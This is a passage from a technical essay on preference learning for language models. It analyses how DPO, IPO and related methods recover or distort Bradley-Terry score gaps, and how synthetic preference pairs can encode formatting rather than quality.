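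Suppose β = 1, the reference policy writes A four times as often as B, and A wins 73% of the comparisons, which is odds of 2.7 to 1. DPO multiplies the two ratios, so it trains the model to write A about 11 times as often as B. The same labels imply different ideal ratios depending on how the annotator chooses. If it judges improvement over the reference policy, the ideal ratio is the 11 to 1 that DPO produces. If it follows the Luce rule, the ideal ratio is 2.7 to 1, and DPO's ratio is too high by a factor of four because it includes the reference policy's ratio.

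Length gives a more practical example. Dumoulin and colleagues trained a language model only on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens (words or parts of words) and used it as a simulated annotator. The model generates long sentences, but it can still assign a higher probability to a short one, because a sentence's probability is a product of one factor per token. Under the Luce rule, the annotator preferred sentences of at most 20 tokens to those of at least 30 tokens 97% of the time, compared with 5% under a variant that adjusts for length. Someone who saw only the labels and assumed the wrong rule would infer the opposite length preference.

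### The cost of measuring large gaps

Even with the right model, large gaps take many more comparisons to measure than small ones. Each comparison provides p(1 − p) of Fisher information about the log-odds, where p is the win rate. After n comparisons, the standard error of the estimated gap is roughly 1 / √(n · p(1 − p)).

| Comparison | Gap | Information p(1 − p) | Expected upsets in 1,000 | Comparisons needed for a standard error of 0.2 |
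|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1 | 0.197 | 269 | about 130 |
| B against C | 5 | 0.0066 | 6.7 | about 3,800 |
| A against C | 6 | 0.0025 | 2.5 | about 10,000 |

A comparison of A with C provides about 80 times less information about the size of the gap than a comparison of A with B. A wins nearly every comparison with C, so the estimate depends on the few that C wins. There is a 78% chance that C wins none of a hundred comparisons. If that happens, the estimated gap is infinite, because a larger gap always fits a perfect record slightly better.

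With more than two responses, this can happen even without a perfect record. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) cites a condition that Lester Ford proved in 1957. Finite and unique estimates exist only if, for every way of splitting the responses into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. If A and B have each beaten the other but C has never beaten either, the data can be used to estimate the score gap between A and B, but not the gap between C and either of them.

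Not knowing exactly how bad C is may do the policy little harm. With β = 2, mistaking the gap of 6 between A and C for 5 raises C's share from 3% to 5%, and mistaking it for 7 lowers the share to 2%. The errors become more serious when a large gap is used to calculate a small one.

*Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) gives an example with three items, two of which, i and j, are never compared directly. In the data, i beats k 99% of the time and k beats j 2% of the time, which implies that i beats j about 67% of the time. Suppose two models both learn the second rate correctly but miss the first by 1%, one learning 99.99% and the other 98.01%. The first model then predicts that i beats j 99.5% of the time by the Bradley-Terry formula (the paper gives 96%), while the second predicts about 50%. Both models fit the compared pairs to within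 one percentage point, but their predictions for i against j differ by about 49 points.

Intermediate responses can reduce the number of comparisons needed to measure a large gap. With two more responses, scoring 7 and 5, one could estimate the gap between A and C by adding up three gaps of 2 points each. Getting the standard error down to 0.2 would then take about 2,100 comparisons in total, instead of 10,000 direct ones. A recipe that keeps only the highest- and lowest-scoring responses keeps the least informative comparison for estimating the size of the gap.

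### Which responses the data compare

Statisticians use a comparison graph to see which score gaps a dataset can determine. The graph has a point for each item and a line between any two items that the judge has compared. A chain of comparisons is enough to determine the gap between two items, even if the judge never compared them directly. But if the graph has separate pieces, all the scores in one piece can shift by the same amount without changing the win rate of any compared pair. The graph must therefore be connected for all the items to share a single scale, as Fang and colleagues note.

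How well the graph is connected also affects the accuracy of the estimates. Han and colleagues describe the comparison graph as an electrical network, in which each compared pair is a wire that conducts better the more often the judge has compared it. The effective resistance between two items is low when many short routes join them, and it rises along a chain, where the resistances add up. For n items whose scores stay within a bounded range, they prove that the error in the estimated gap between i and j is, up to a constant and with high probability, at most

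√(R_ij · log n) + (log n)² / λ₂

R_ij is the effective resistance between the two items. λ₂ is the spectral gap, which measures how well connected the whole graph is and is zero when the graph is disconnected. The score gap between two items can therefore be hard to estimate either because few paths join them or because the graph as a whole has a bottleneck.

This theory fits tennis players, who meet many opponents, but preference data for language models look very different. In the binarised version of UltraFeedback, each prompt contributes a single line between two responses. No line joins responses to different prompts, so the graph, taken literally, consists of tens of thousands of separate pieces. Responses that no one sampled aren't in the graph.

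The missing connections have to come from what the network learns on other prompts. A reward model scores every response to every prompt with one function, and DPO does the same with one policy, so training on one prompt affects the scores on others. Suppose the data for a prompt contain only A over C, and the model has learned from other prompts that the gap between such responses is 6. B's score is still undetermined. One scorer might give it 8 and another 4, and both would fit the data equally well. With β = 2, B's share is 37% under the first and 7% under the second. Whether the model scores B correctly depends on what it has learned about similar responses from comparisons on other prompts.

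### Margin and connectivity

Pukdee and colleagues build this dependence on generalisation into a measure that they call connectivity. Take two scoring functions f and g that the network could represent, and ask how much they disagree on the compared pairs relative to how much they disagree across all the responses that matter. Connectivity is the smallest value of this ratio:

λ = minimum over f and g of [ average of (gap under f − gap under g)² on compared pairs ] / [ average variance of f − g across the responses to a prompt ]

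If λ is close to zero, some pair of functions agrees on nearly all the training comparisons but differs elsewhere, like the two scorers that disagreed about B. When there is only one prompt and each response has its own free score, the measure reduces to the spectral gap times the number of responses.

The other quantity in their analysis is the margin, which is the true gap between two responses. A learned scorer puts a pair in the right order whenever its error in the gap is smaller than the gap itself. Pukdee and colleagues combine this with connectivity in three steps:

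1. The average squared error in the gaps is at most a constant times C / λ, where C is a complexity term that grows with the flexibility of the network and shrinks as the number of training pairs grows.
2. By Markov's inequality, the share of pairs with an error of at least k is then at most a constant times C / (k²λ).
3. Every pair with a true gap of at least k and an error below k is in the right order.

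For any k, the accuracy is therefore at least

P(true gap ≥ k) − D · C / (k²λ)

where D is a constant. Larger margins and better connectivity both raise this guarantee. But C also contains a factor that grows with the range of scores the model allows, and that factor is one over the value of p(1 − p) at the largest possible gap. If gaps can reach 6, it is about 400. Large gaps thus make a pair easier to put in order and harder to measure. The bound is also a worst case, so a dataset with low connectivity can still produce an accurate scorer.

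Pukdee and colleagues tested how score gaps affect learning, using 16 artificial items and scores from a small neural network. They compared training on the original scores with training on rank-normalised scores, which keep the same order but are evenly spaced. With few training pairs, the scorer trained on evenly spaced scores ordered substantially more pairs correctly, and its advantage was largest on pairs with the smallest original gaps. The difference narrowed with more training pairs.

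This supports the theory, but accuracy here means getting the order right. Spacing the scores evenly helps with the order by replacing the real gaps with invented ones. If B is nearly as good as A, that information is lost before training begins.

The connectivity experiment kept the original scores and changed which responses appeared as rejected ones. These ranged from nearly all easy negatives, which had very low scores, to nearly all hard negatives, which had high scores. The chosen responses changed too, so that the win rates stayed correct. Connectivity was highest, at 4.0, with a slight preference for low-scoring rejected responses. It fell to 0.03 with the easiest negatives and 0.006 with the hardest.

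Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. In a further test, choosing the rejected responses to maximise connectivity improved accuracy only when the margins were large.

They also applied the measures to four real datasets. They took 10,000 preference pairs from each dataset and used them to train a linear scorer on the internal representations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tested all four scorers on the same UltraFeedback pairs, which a separate reward model had relabelled.

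| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF emphasise safety, while the UltraFeedback test covers general instructions. Both datasets have larger margins than SHP but lower connectivity to the test pairs, and their scorers were less accurate. UltraFeedback also has lower connectivity than SHP, but it has the largest margins and gave the best result. Pukdee and colleagues conclude that a good scorer needs both large margins and high connectivity to the test pairs.

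Four datasets are too few to establish this firmly, and the pattern has exceptions. PKU-SafeRLHF has about a quarter of the connectivity of HH-RLHF and a slightly smaller margin, yet its scorer did slightly better. UltraFeedback's scorer did best, even though its training pairs have lower connectivity to the UltraFeedback test than SHP's do. One possible reason for these exceptions is that, for a linear scorer, connectivity depends only on the direction that the training pairs cover worst. UltraFeedback may also have done best because its training and test pairs come from the same source.

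The margins in the table are between learned scores, because the true scores are unknown. The test again measures only whether each pair is in the right order, so a scorer could reach 82% and still be wrong about the size of most gaps. Accuracy on held-out pairs is therefore weak evidence that training has recovered those sizes, which determine how much probability the best policy gives to each response.

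## What happens when every label is certain

### The same labels from different scores

Win rates reveal score gaps only if the verdicts sometimes vary. When a recipe labels pairs by comparing fixed scores, it labels a given pair the same way every time, so the label is certain and records only which score was higher.

Suppose one scorer gives A, B and C scores of 9, 8 and 3, and another gives them 9, 4 and 3. Both put A over B, B over C and A over C, so their labels are identical however many pairs the developer collects. But the best policies differ, as the table shows for β = 1 and a reference policy that gives each response one third:

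| Scores | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 8, 3 | 73% | 27% | 0.2% |
| 9, 4, 3 | 99% | 0.7% | 0.2% |

A method that trains on the labels alone will treat the two cases alike, so it must get at least one of them wrong.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi et al., 2024) warns against confusing a certain label with a single verdict from a noisy judge. If the label is certain, the log-odds are infinite, whereas after one noisy verdict they are unknown and more verdicts would help. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland et al., 2024) points out that a few noisy verdicts can easily all agree. A response that wins 80% of the time will win three comparisons in a row about half the time. When the verdicts all agree, DPO fits a win rate of 100%, so much of what follows also applies to noisy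 judges that see each pair only once.

### An impossibility theorem for ordinal data

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove a more general result about ordinal data, meaning data that record only which response is better. It concerns trade-offs between prompts and has four premises:

1. An evaluator has preferences over whole models, and these satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility. Comparing two models then amounts to comparing their total expected reward across prompts, where prompts that matter more have larger gaps.
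2. The training method receives only ordinal labels, each comparing two responses to the same prompt.
3. The method has to choose from a limited set of feasible models. In the proof there are two, which differ on two prompts. Model 1 is better on the first prompt and model 2 on the second.
4. Two evaluators agree on which response to each prompt is better, but disagree about which prompt matters more. The first evaluator prefers model 1 overall, and the second prefers model 2.

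Both evaluators produce the same labels, so the method returns the same model for both, even though one of them prefers the other model. Therefore, no ordinal method can pick the best feasible model for every possible evaluator, even with unlimited data. In an example from the paper, one model fixes a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100, while another makes two small improvements worth 0.2 each. The second model wins two of the three comparisons.

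The third premise matters because if some feasible model gave the better answer to both prompts, both evaluators would prefer it, and the order would be enough to find it. Whitfill and Slocum argue that real training involves trade-offs. They tracked 100 validation examples during a DPO run and found that 27% had a higher loss at the end than at the start, although the overall loss fell. Some of those increases may reflect poor generalisation rather than a conflict between prompts. But limiting how far the policy can move from the reference policy also creates trade-offs, even for a very flexible network.

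The second premise rules out using win rates to tell the two evaluators apart. If the verdicts varied as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, the evaluators would have different win rates, and enough repeated comparisons would reveal the difference. Whitfill and Slocum argue that win rates can still be a poor measure of importance. Nearly everyone prefers a response without an obvious spelling error to one with such an error, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice. Both win rates are therefore close to 100%, although the difference in medical advice matters far more.

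The theorem describes the worst case. It shows that some evaluator will be badly served, but not how often this happens or how much a typical policy loses.

### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum propose asking people how much they would pay to replace one response with another. Five labellers gave hypothetical amounts for more than 25,000 pairs, taken from an Anthropic dataset and from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. The labellers said this took roughly 6–10% longer than choosing a winner. The method built on these data, CDPO, trains the gap between two implicit rewards to match the amount w that a labeller would pay to move from response y to response y′:

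( β log(π(y′|x) / π_ref(y′|x)) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) − w )²

Three experiments compared CDPO with DPO. In the first, the two candidate models differed on only three prompts, so labellers could say which model they preferred overall. CDPO favoured the model they preferred in 90% of 401 cases and DPO did so in 83%. The methods disagreed in only 48 cases, so the ranking of the responses was usually enough to make the same choice.

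The second experiment is closest to a synthetic pipeline. A reward model scored pairs of responses from UltraFeedback. DPO used only the sign of the gap between the two scores, while CDPO used its size. The same reward model gave Mistral-7B an average reward 50% higher after training with CDPO than with DPO. The two methods did about equally well on validation pairs with small gaps, and CDPO did better on those with larger ones. This suggests that discarding the size of the gaps can lower the reward a model reaches, but CDPO also uses a different loss, which may account for some of the difference.

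The third experiment used the willingness-to-pay data:

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, only pairs with a difference in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, only pairs with a difference in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

CDPO gave the preferred response about as often as DPO overall, but more often on the pairs that labellers valued most. It did worse on style. These results would fit with the amounts leading training to favour some prompts at the expense of others, although most of the differences are small.

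### A loss without a finite minimum

When a label is certain, widening the gap between the two implicit rewards always reduces the DPO loss. The loss falls from 0.69 at a gap of 0 to 0.31 at 1 and 0.007 at 5, and it has no minimum at any finite gap.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues explain that a win rate of 100% implies an infinite reward gap, and that the best policy for such a gap gives the rejected response a probability of zero, whatever the value of β. The coefficient β is meant to control the distance from the reference policy, but here it has no effect on the policy that training moves toward.

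In practice training stops long before that, so the learned gap depends on when it stops. If a single parameter controls the gap of one isolated pair and the steps are small, the gap grows roughly with the logarithm of the training time. Reaching a gap of 5 takes about 56 times as long as reaching a gap of 1. The learning rate and β affect how fast the gap grows, but the difference between the original scores does not. If A over B and A over C were two such pairs with the same training schedule, they would have the same learned gap even if their original score differences were not equal.

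*Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) uses a simple model in which training on a pair stops once the gradient falls below a tolerance ε. The chosen response's log-probability relative to the reference policy then exceeds the rejected one's by

log(β/ε − 1) / β

With ε = 0.01, this is 22 for β = 0.1 and 2.6 for β = 2, so the larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference. But for β = 0.02 it is zero, because the gradient is already at the tolerance when training begins. Raising β from 0.02 to 0.1 therefore moves the policy further from the reference. The paper reports the same pattern in training on HelpSteer3, a preference dataset. The KL divergence per token rose from 0.04 to 0.83 as β increased to 0.002, then fell to 0.54 at the next value tested.

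Real pairs also share parameters. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, studied logistic regression on data that a linear rule can classify perfectly. The weights grow without limit, but their direction slowly settles on the one with the maximum margin. Among all weights of a given size, these make the smallest gap as large as possible. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends this to DPO by treating the effect of a parameter change on each pair's gap as linear. If some parameter change can order every pair correctly, DPO's updates converge to the maximum-margin direction. The relative sizes of the gaps then depend on how the network represents the pairs and not on the judge's scores. (If the network treats two pairs with opposite labels alike, the loss can have a finite minimum after all.)

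The running example shows how this works. Give A, B and C a parameter each and train on all three labels, with β = 1. By symmetry, the gap between A and B always equals the gap between B and C, although the true gaps are 1 and 5 for one scorer and 5 and 1 for the other. As training continues, the policy passes through these values:

| Gap between neighbours | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
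| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 2 | 87% | 12% | 2% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.005% |

A developer who stopped training when A reached 73%, its correct share under the first scorer, would get 21% for B and 6% for C, which is over 30 times C's correct share. When Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues simulated DPO training on these three labels, the model ended up always choosing A at every value of β they tried.

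They suggest this may be less of a problem in the older approach, which fits a reward model first. Developers usually regularise reward models, which keeps the gaps finite, and a policy trained on finite rewards stays closer to the reference policy. DPO skips that step and loses its regularising effect.

### When no response is both chosen and rejected

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, describe the policies that would exactly minimise the DPO loss on such data. They assume that no response appears in more than one pair and that the policy can set the probability of each response separately. A policy then minimises the loss if and only if the total probability of the rejected responses goes to zero and every chosen response keeps some probability, however small. A larger β can slow training, but it doesn't change the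 set of minimisers.

Suppose the data contain only comparisons in which A is preferred to C. Once C's probability reaches zero, the loss is as low as possible whether the policy gives A 99% and a third response, B, 1%, or gives A 1% and B 99%. The second policy is the extreme case of likelihood displacement, where the chosen response is left with almost no probability.

The condition on the pairs is realistic for synthetic data, since recipes often keep one pair per prompt. The condition on the policy is less realistic, because training on one response also changes the probabilities of others. Fisch and colleagues argue that it is more realistic than it looks, because models have billions of parameters and far fewer training pairs. Their result shows that the loss does not rule out these degenerate policies, but not that training will produce them. They propose training the policy to match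 the finite gaps between a reward model's scores.

### IPO and its fixed target

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trace the infinite gaps to the use of log-odds. When the Bradley-Terry model holds, DPO's best policy maximises the average log-odds of winning, minus the penalty for leaving the reference policy. Raising a win rate from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 to the log-odds, while raising it from 50% to 60% adds only 0.4. Their alternative, identity preference optimization or IPO, replaces the log-odds with the win rate itself, which can't exceed 1:

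average of P(y beats y′) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here y comes from the policy and y′ from a fixed distribution μ, which also supplies the responses in the training pairs. If w(y) is the average win rate of y against responses from μ, the best policy is

π\*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( w(y) / β )

Suppose there are only two responses, A and C, which are equally likely under both π_ref and μ, and A always beats C. A's average win rate is 75%, because half its opponents are copies of itself and each counts as half a win. C's is 25%. The best IPO policy gives A a probability of 62% when β = 1 and 99.3% when β = 0.1, so β again controls the distance from the reference policy. DPO would push A's probability towards 100% in both cases.

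To train on pairs, IPO minimises the average of

( log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)) − 1/(2β) )²

The target comes from counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0, each divided by β. Every pair enters the calculation twice, once in each order, with targets of 1/β and 0, and the best compromise is 1/(2β). Because the loss is squared, it rises again if the policy overshoots the target. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) notes that nothing similarly limits the minimiser of the DPO loss on a finite dataset. The paper also describes SLiC, which stops pushing a pair apart once the gap in implicit rewards reaches 1.

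IPO's drawback is that it uses the same target for every pair. Rho (2025) points out in *Margin Adaptive DPO* that this target is always 1/2 in units of implicit reward. If A over B and A over C are isolated pairs, both end up with a gap of 1/2, although the true gaps are 1 and 6. IPO also exaggerates true gaps below 1/2. CDPO has the same form as IPO but replaces 1/2 with the measured gap, so comparing it with IPO would isolate the value of the extra information better than comparing it with DPO.

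When pairs overlap, the gaps can differ, but they depend on which comparisons the dataset includes. More evidence that one response is better than another can bring their scores closer together. If the dataset has A over B and B over C, IPO sets the gap between A and C to 1. Adding A over C, which the other two labels already imply, reduces that gap to 2/3, because the new pair also has a target of 1/2. Fisch and colleagues prove this for chains of any length. In a chain of ten responses, adding all the implied comparisons reduces the gap between the best and the worst from 4.5 to 0.9.

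If all labels are certain, a response's average win rate depends only on which responses it beats. With β = 1 and both π_ref and μ uniform, IPO's best policy gives A, B and C 45%, 32% and 23%, whether their scores were 9, 8 and 3 or 9, 4 and 3. IPO therefore avoids infinite gaps between responses but cannot recover the size of the gaps in the original scores. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on toy problems with three or four responses, and left experiments with language models to later work.

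### Whether training learns the order

When every label is certain, the labels still record which response the scorer prefers in each pair. *Mind the Gap* (2026) proves that on a finite dataset, a model flexible enough to order every pair correctly will do so if it minimises the DPO loss. The proof relies on the model being able to drive the gaps to infinity, so the guarantee doesn't cover a model that stops earlier.

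*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that DPO's loss targets the order of the implicit rewards. A pair counts as correct if training has made the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one than it was under the reference policy. The paper proves that the shortfall in this kind of accuracy is at most √2 times the square root of the excess loss. However, even in a pair that counts as correct, the rejected response can still be more likely than the chosen one.

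Suppose the reference policy gives B four times the probability of A, and the scores are 9 for A and 8 for B. With β = 1, the best policy multiplies the odds of A against B by 2.7, which leaves B about 1.5 times as likely as A. B correctly remains more likely because the objective also rewards staying near the reference policy. But if A always beats B in the labels, the DPO loss keeps falling as A becomes more likely than B and the gap grows.

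Chen and colleagues measured how often models give the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one, which they call ranking accuracy. Popular preference-tuned models, including Llama 2 7B Chat and Zephyr 7B DPO, were mostly below 60% on common preference datasets. On AlpacaFarm, a dataset with several raters per pair, four such models scored between 40% and 42%. The scores were low partly because chosen responses are often longer, and longer texts have lower total probabilities. Adjusted for length, the scores were 53% or 54%.

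Chen and colleagues also calculated the accuracy that perfect training would reach, given each pair's win rate among the raters. For the unadjusted scores, the median over a range of β values was 93% to 99%, far above what the models achieved. The formula gives infinite odds when the raters are unanimous, so they replaced the 100% win rate with a slightly lower one. The ideal accuracies therefore depend partly on how they treated unanimous labels.

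To see what happens during training, they ran DPO on HH-RLHF with GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B, using three random seeds for each. In the Pythia 2.8B run they describe in detail, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrongly ordered pairs by the time the validation loss was lowest. The loss fell mostly because the gaps widened in pairs that the model already ordered correctly. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit. Stopping early avoids extreme gaps but leaves most of the wrongly ordered pairs uncorrected.

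A short calculation shows why these pairs are hard to correct. Let c be the log of the rejected response's probability divided by the chosen one's, both under the reference policy. Chen and colleagues prove that the trained policy has the right order exactly when the DPO loss on the pair is at most

−log σ(βc)

The loss starts at 0.69. With β = 0.1, it has to fall to 0.31 if c = 10, and to 0.007 if c = 50, before the policy stops favouring the rejected response. Differences of this size can easily arise between long responses because the log-probabilities of their tokens add up. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) describes the same problem as a negative target margin. If the reference policy favours the rejected response, the trained policy can reach a low loss while still favouring that response.

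DPO gives more weight to pairs whose implicit rewards are in the wrong order. Because DPO fails to correct such pairs, *FocalPO* (2025) concentrates on the ones the model already orders correctly. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) introduces HyPO, which instead changes how the loss uses the reference policy. In its tests with Llama-3-8B, the order of the probabilities agreed with the labels for 55.9% of pairs after DPO, 56.3% with an added loss term that imitates the chosen responses, and 60.4% after HyPO. HyPO also raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions, from 24.3% to 28.8%.

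Sometimes even the order of the implicit rewards comes out wrong. Gopalan and colleagues simulated their single-parameter policy with three responses that score 1, 2 and 0. They used 50 comparisons between the first and third responses and only five for each of the other two pairs. DPO lowered the probability of the best response from one third to 21%, the lowest of the three, and IPO also reversed the order. With ten comparisons for each pair, DPO raised the probability of the best response to 48%.

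Higher ranking accuracy does not always mean better answers. Chen and colleagues found that ranking accuracy and the win rate of the model's own responses rose together early in training. Once the model had moved far from the reference policy, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell.

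## When a Bradley-Terry score fits synthetic pairs, and what it measures

The calculations so far mostly assumed that a set of scores lies behind the labels and that training tries to recover it. For synthetic pairs this assumption combines three questions:

- Does any set of scores reproduce the win rates in the data?
- If so, do those scores measure how good the responses are?
- Can the policy in training express them?

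How well a Bradley-Terry score fits synthetic pairs is largely independent of what the score measures. Pairs made without a judge can fit the model perfectly while the scores mostly reflect formatting. Even a judge with perfect scores can make a policy worse if the policy cannot represent those scores.

### The condition for a fit

Pukdee and colleagues define win rates from the data alone, so the definition also covers pairs that no one judged. P(y, y′) is the probability that a pair drawn for a given prompt has y as the chosen response and y′ as the rejected one. The win rate of y over y′ is P(y, y′) / (P(y, y′) + P(y′, y)), the share of pairs made up of these two responses in which y is chosen.

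They prove that some set of scores reproduces all these win rates exactly when there is a positive function h with

P(y, y′) / P(y′, y) = h(y) / h(y′)

for every two responses that meet in the data. The score of y is then log h(y). In practice this means that odds must multiply. If D beats E at 3 to 1 and E beats F at 5 to 1, then D must beat F at 15 to 1.

Most possible sets of win rates fail this test. Fang and colleagues point out that n items have n(n − 1)/2 win rates, which could take any values, but the Bradley-Terry model has only n − 1 free scores. Three responses have three win rates and two free scores, and ten have 45 and nine. With only two responses to a prompt, there is one win rate and one free score, so any win rate strictly between 0% and 100% fits. A dataset with one pair per prompt can therefore fail the test only across prompts, when one network has to score them all.

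There is a simple way to make pairs that always pass. Suppose one source, p₊, writes the chosen response and another, p₋, writes the rejected one, and neither sees what the other wrote. Then P(y, y′) = p₊(y) · p₋(y′), and the ratio in the condition becomes

( p₊(y) / p₋(y) ) / ( p₊(y′) / p₋(y′) )

This has the required form, with h(y) = p₊(y) / p₋(y). Pukdee and colleagues also prove a converse, that two independent sources can produce any Bradley-Terry pattern of win rates. For given scores r, the rejected responses can come from any distribution μ that covers all the responses, and the chosen ones from a distribution proportional to μ(y) · exp(r(y)).

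### Two models, one batch, or an edit

Pairing a strong model's output with a weak model's is the clearest case of two independent sources. The pairs in *Olmo 3* that set Qwen3-32B against Qwen3-0.6B are an example, as long as each model saw only the prompt. Suppose the strong model answers D, E and F with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the weak model with 20%, 30% and 50%. The odds that D beats E are then (0.6 × 0.3) to (0.3 × 0.2), or 3 to 1. The odds that E beats F are 5 to 1, and the odds that D beats F are 15 to 1, the product of the other two odds, as the condition requires.

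A Bradley-Terry score can still fit the pairs after a developer filters them. A filter multiplies P(y, y′) by the probability of keeping the pair. That probability cancels from the ratio if it doesn't depend on which response is the chosen one, as when the filter drops pairs with very unequal lengths. It doesn't cancel if the filter keeps only pairs whose chosen response is the longer one. Each pair can then appear in only one order, so every label becomes certain.

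The best and worst responses from one batch are not independent draws, because whether each is selected depends on the other responses in the batch. If the scores used to rank the responses are fixed, the label for every pair is certain, and no finite Bradley-Terry scores can fit those labels exactly.

If the judge's ratings vary from call to call, the outcome depends on the batch size. Suppose responses A, B and C have scores of 9, 8 and 3, and each rating includes independent Gumbel noise with a scale of one. In a direct comparison, A beats B at odds of 2.7 to 1. But if the recipe pairs the highest-rated response with the lowest-rated one, A and B form a pair only when C's rating falls between theirs, and A is then chosen over B at odds of 7.4 to 1.

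| Comparison | Gap in the judge's scores | Gap fitted to best-and-worst pairs |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1 | 2.0 |
| B against C | 5 | 5.3 |
| A against C | 6 | 7.3 |

In the last column, the values for A over B and B over C add up to the value for A over C, so a Bradley-Terry score fits these pairs even though the two responses in each pair are not independent. But this score puts A and B twice as far apart as the judge's score does. Adding a fourth response with a score of 5 to the batch makes the fit inexact. The odds of A over C are then about a quarter lower than the odds of A over B and B over C imply.

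Pukdee and colleagues give editing as an example of a strong violation of independence. If someone makes the chosen response by revising the rejected one, the Bradley-Terry model may be wrong for the data. Let q(y′) be the probability that the original writer produces y′, and e(y | y′) the probability that the editor turns y′ into y. Then P(y, y′) = q(y′) · e(y | y′), so by the condition, a score fits only if every loop of edits is equally likely in both directions. An editor that tends to turn D into E, E into F and F back into D fails this test because the labels form a cycle.

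An editor can pass the test and produce scores that fit perfectly but reward responses for being rare. Suppose it makes random changes that improve nothing and is as likely to turn y into y′ as y′ into y. The edit probabilities cancel, so the odds that y beats y′ are q(y′) / q(y), and the score of y is −log q(y). If the original writer gives D 60% of the time and F 10% of the time, F beats D at odds of 6 to 1.

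A developer who knows how the pairs were made can often work out whether a score fits, though testing this from the finished data is harder. Standard independence tests exist for simple variables, but Pukdee and colleagues caution that they may be difficult to apply to high-dimensional data such as text.

### A score for authorship

When the pairs come from two independent sources, the score that fits them is

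r(y) = log( p₊(y) / p₋(y) )

up to a constant. This is the log of how much more often the strong source writes y than the weak source does. The same ratio appears in noise-contrastive estimation, a method that fits a statistical model by training it to tell real data from artificial noise. A scorer trained on such pairs is in effect an authorship detector.

Suppose the strong source uses bullet points in 80% of its answers, the weak source uses them in 20%, and the answers are otherwise alike. A bulleted answer then scores ln(0.8 / 0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39, and a plain one scores ln(0.2 / 0.8) ≈ −1.39. The gap is 2.77, so a bulleted answer beats a plain one 94% of the time, whether or not bullet points help the reader.

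Real differences in quality enter the score in the same way and have to compete with the formatting. Suppose the strong source is also right 90% of the time and the weak one 60%, and that being right has nothing to do with using bullets. A right answer then gains ln(0.9 / 0.6) ≈ 0.41 and a wrong one loses ln(0.4 / 0.1) ≈ 1.39, which gives these totals:

| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Right, with bullets | 1.79 |
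| Wrong, with bullets | 0.00 |
| Right, plain | −0.98 |
| Wrong, plain | −2.77 |

Every label correctly records which model wrote each answer, and the Bradley-Terry model fits the pairs exactly. But the score measures how well a feature separates the two models' answers, which differ more in format than in accuracy. So a wrong answer with bullets beats a right one without them 73% of the time.

DPO can make a model use bullets more often than the strong source does. The formula from Pan and colleagues raises the ratio p₊ / p₋ to the power 1/β. A model that starts as the weak source therefore matches the strong source's 80% at β = 1, but uses bullets 98% of the time at β = 0.5 and almost always at β = 0.1. The model in the toy test by Geng and colleagues overshot in a similar way, producing an extreme number of headings.

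The score is a good measure of quality if the two sources differ mainly in quality. A developer can try to arrange this, for example by giving both models the same formatting instructions, but can't confirm it from the win rates. By the converse theorem, any win rates that fit the Bradley-Terry model could have come from two sources. So a good fit is no evidence that the labels reflect a judgment of quality, even when a judge made them.

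If a developer already has scores worth teaching, they can use the same result in reverse to build pairs that encode those scores. Pukdee and colleagues call two sources BT-consistent with a target score r\* if p₊(y) = exp(r\*(y)) · p₋(y), and they build the training data for their simulations this way. In the running example, the rejected response would be A, B or C with equal probability, and the chosen one would be A 73% of the time, B 27% and C 0.2%. Leaving out pairs of identical responses, A beats B at 2.7 to 1, so the labels preserve the score gap of 1 between A and B, which sorting the scores would lose.

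### The closest fit when no score fits

Training returns a set of scores even if none reproduces the win rates. Pukdee and colleagues' result on the Bradley-Terry loss implies that these scores minimize the average KL divergence between the true and fitted win rates. The average weights each pair by how often it appears in the data, whichever response won, so the fitted scores depend on which comparisons the developer collected.

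When some score fits exactly and the model can represent it, the weights don't matter, because every term can be zero at once. When none fits, they do. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 73% of the time, as could happen with a judge that knows the right order but misreports 27% of its verdicts at random. The first two win rates imply that A should beat C 88% of the time, so the model has to compromise:

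| Share of comparisons (A–B, B–C, A–C) | Fitted win rate, A over B and B over C | Fitted win rate, A over C |
|---|---|---|
| One third each | 66% | 80% |
| 45%, 45%, 10% | 70% | 85% |
| 5%, 5%, 90% | 63% | 74% |

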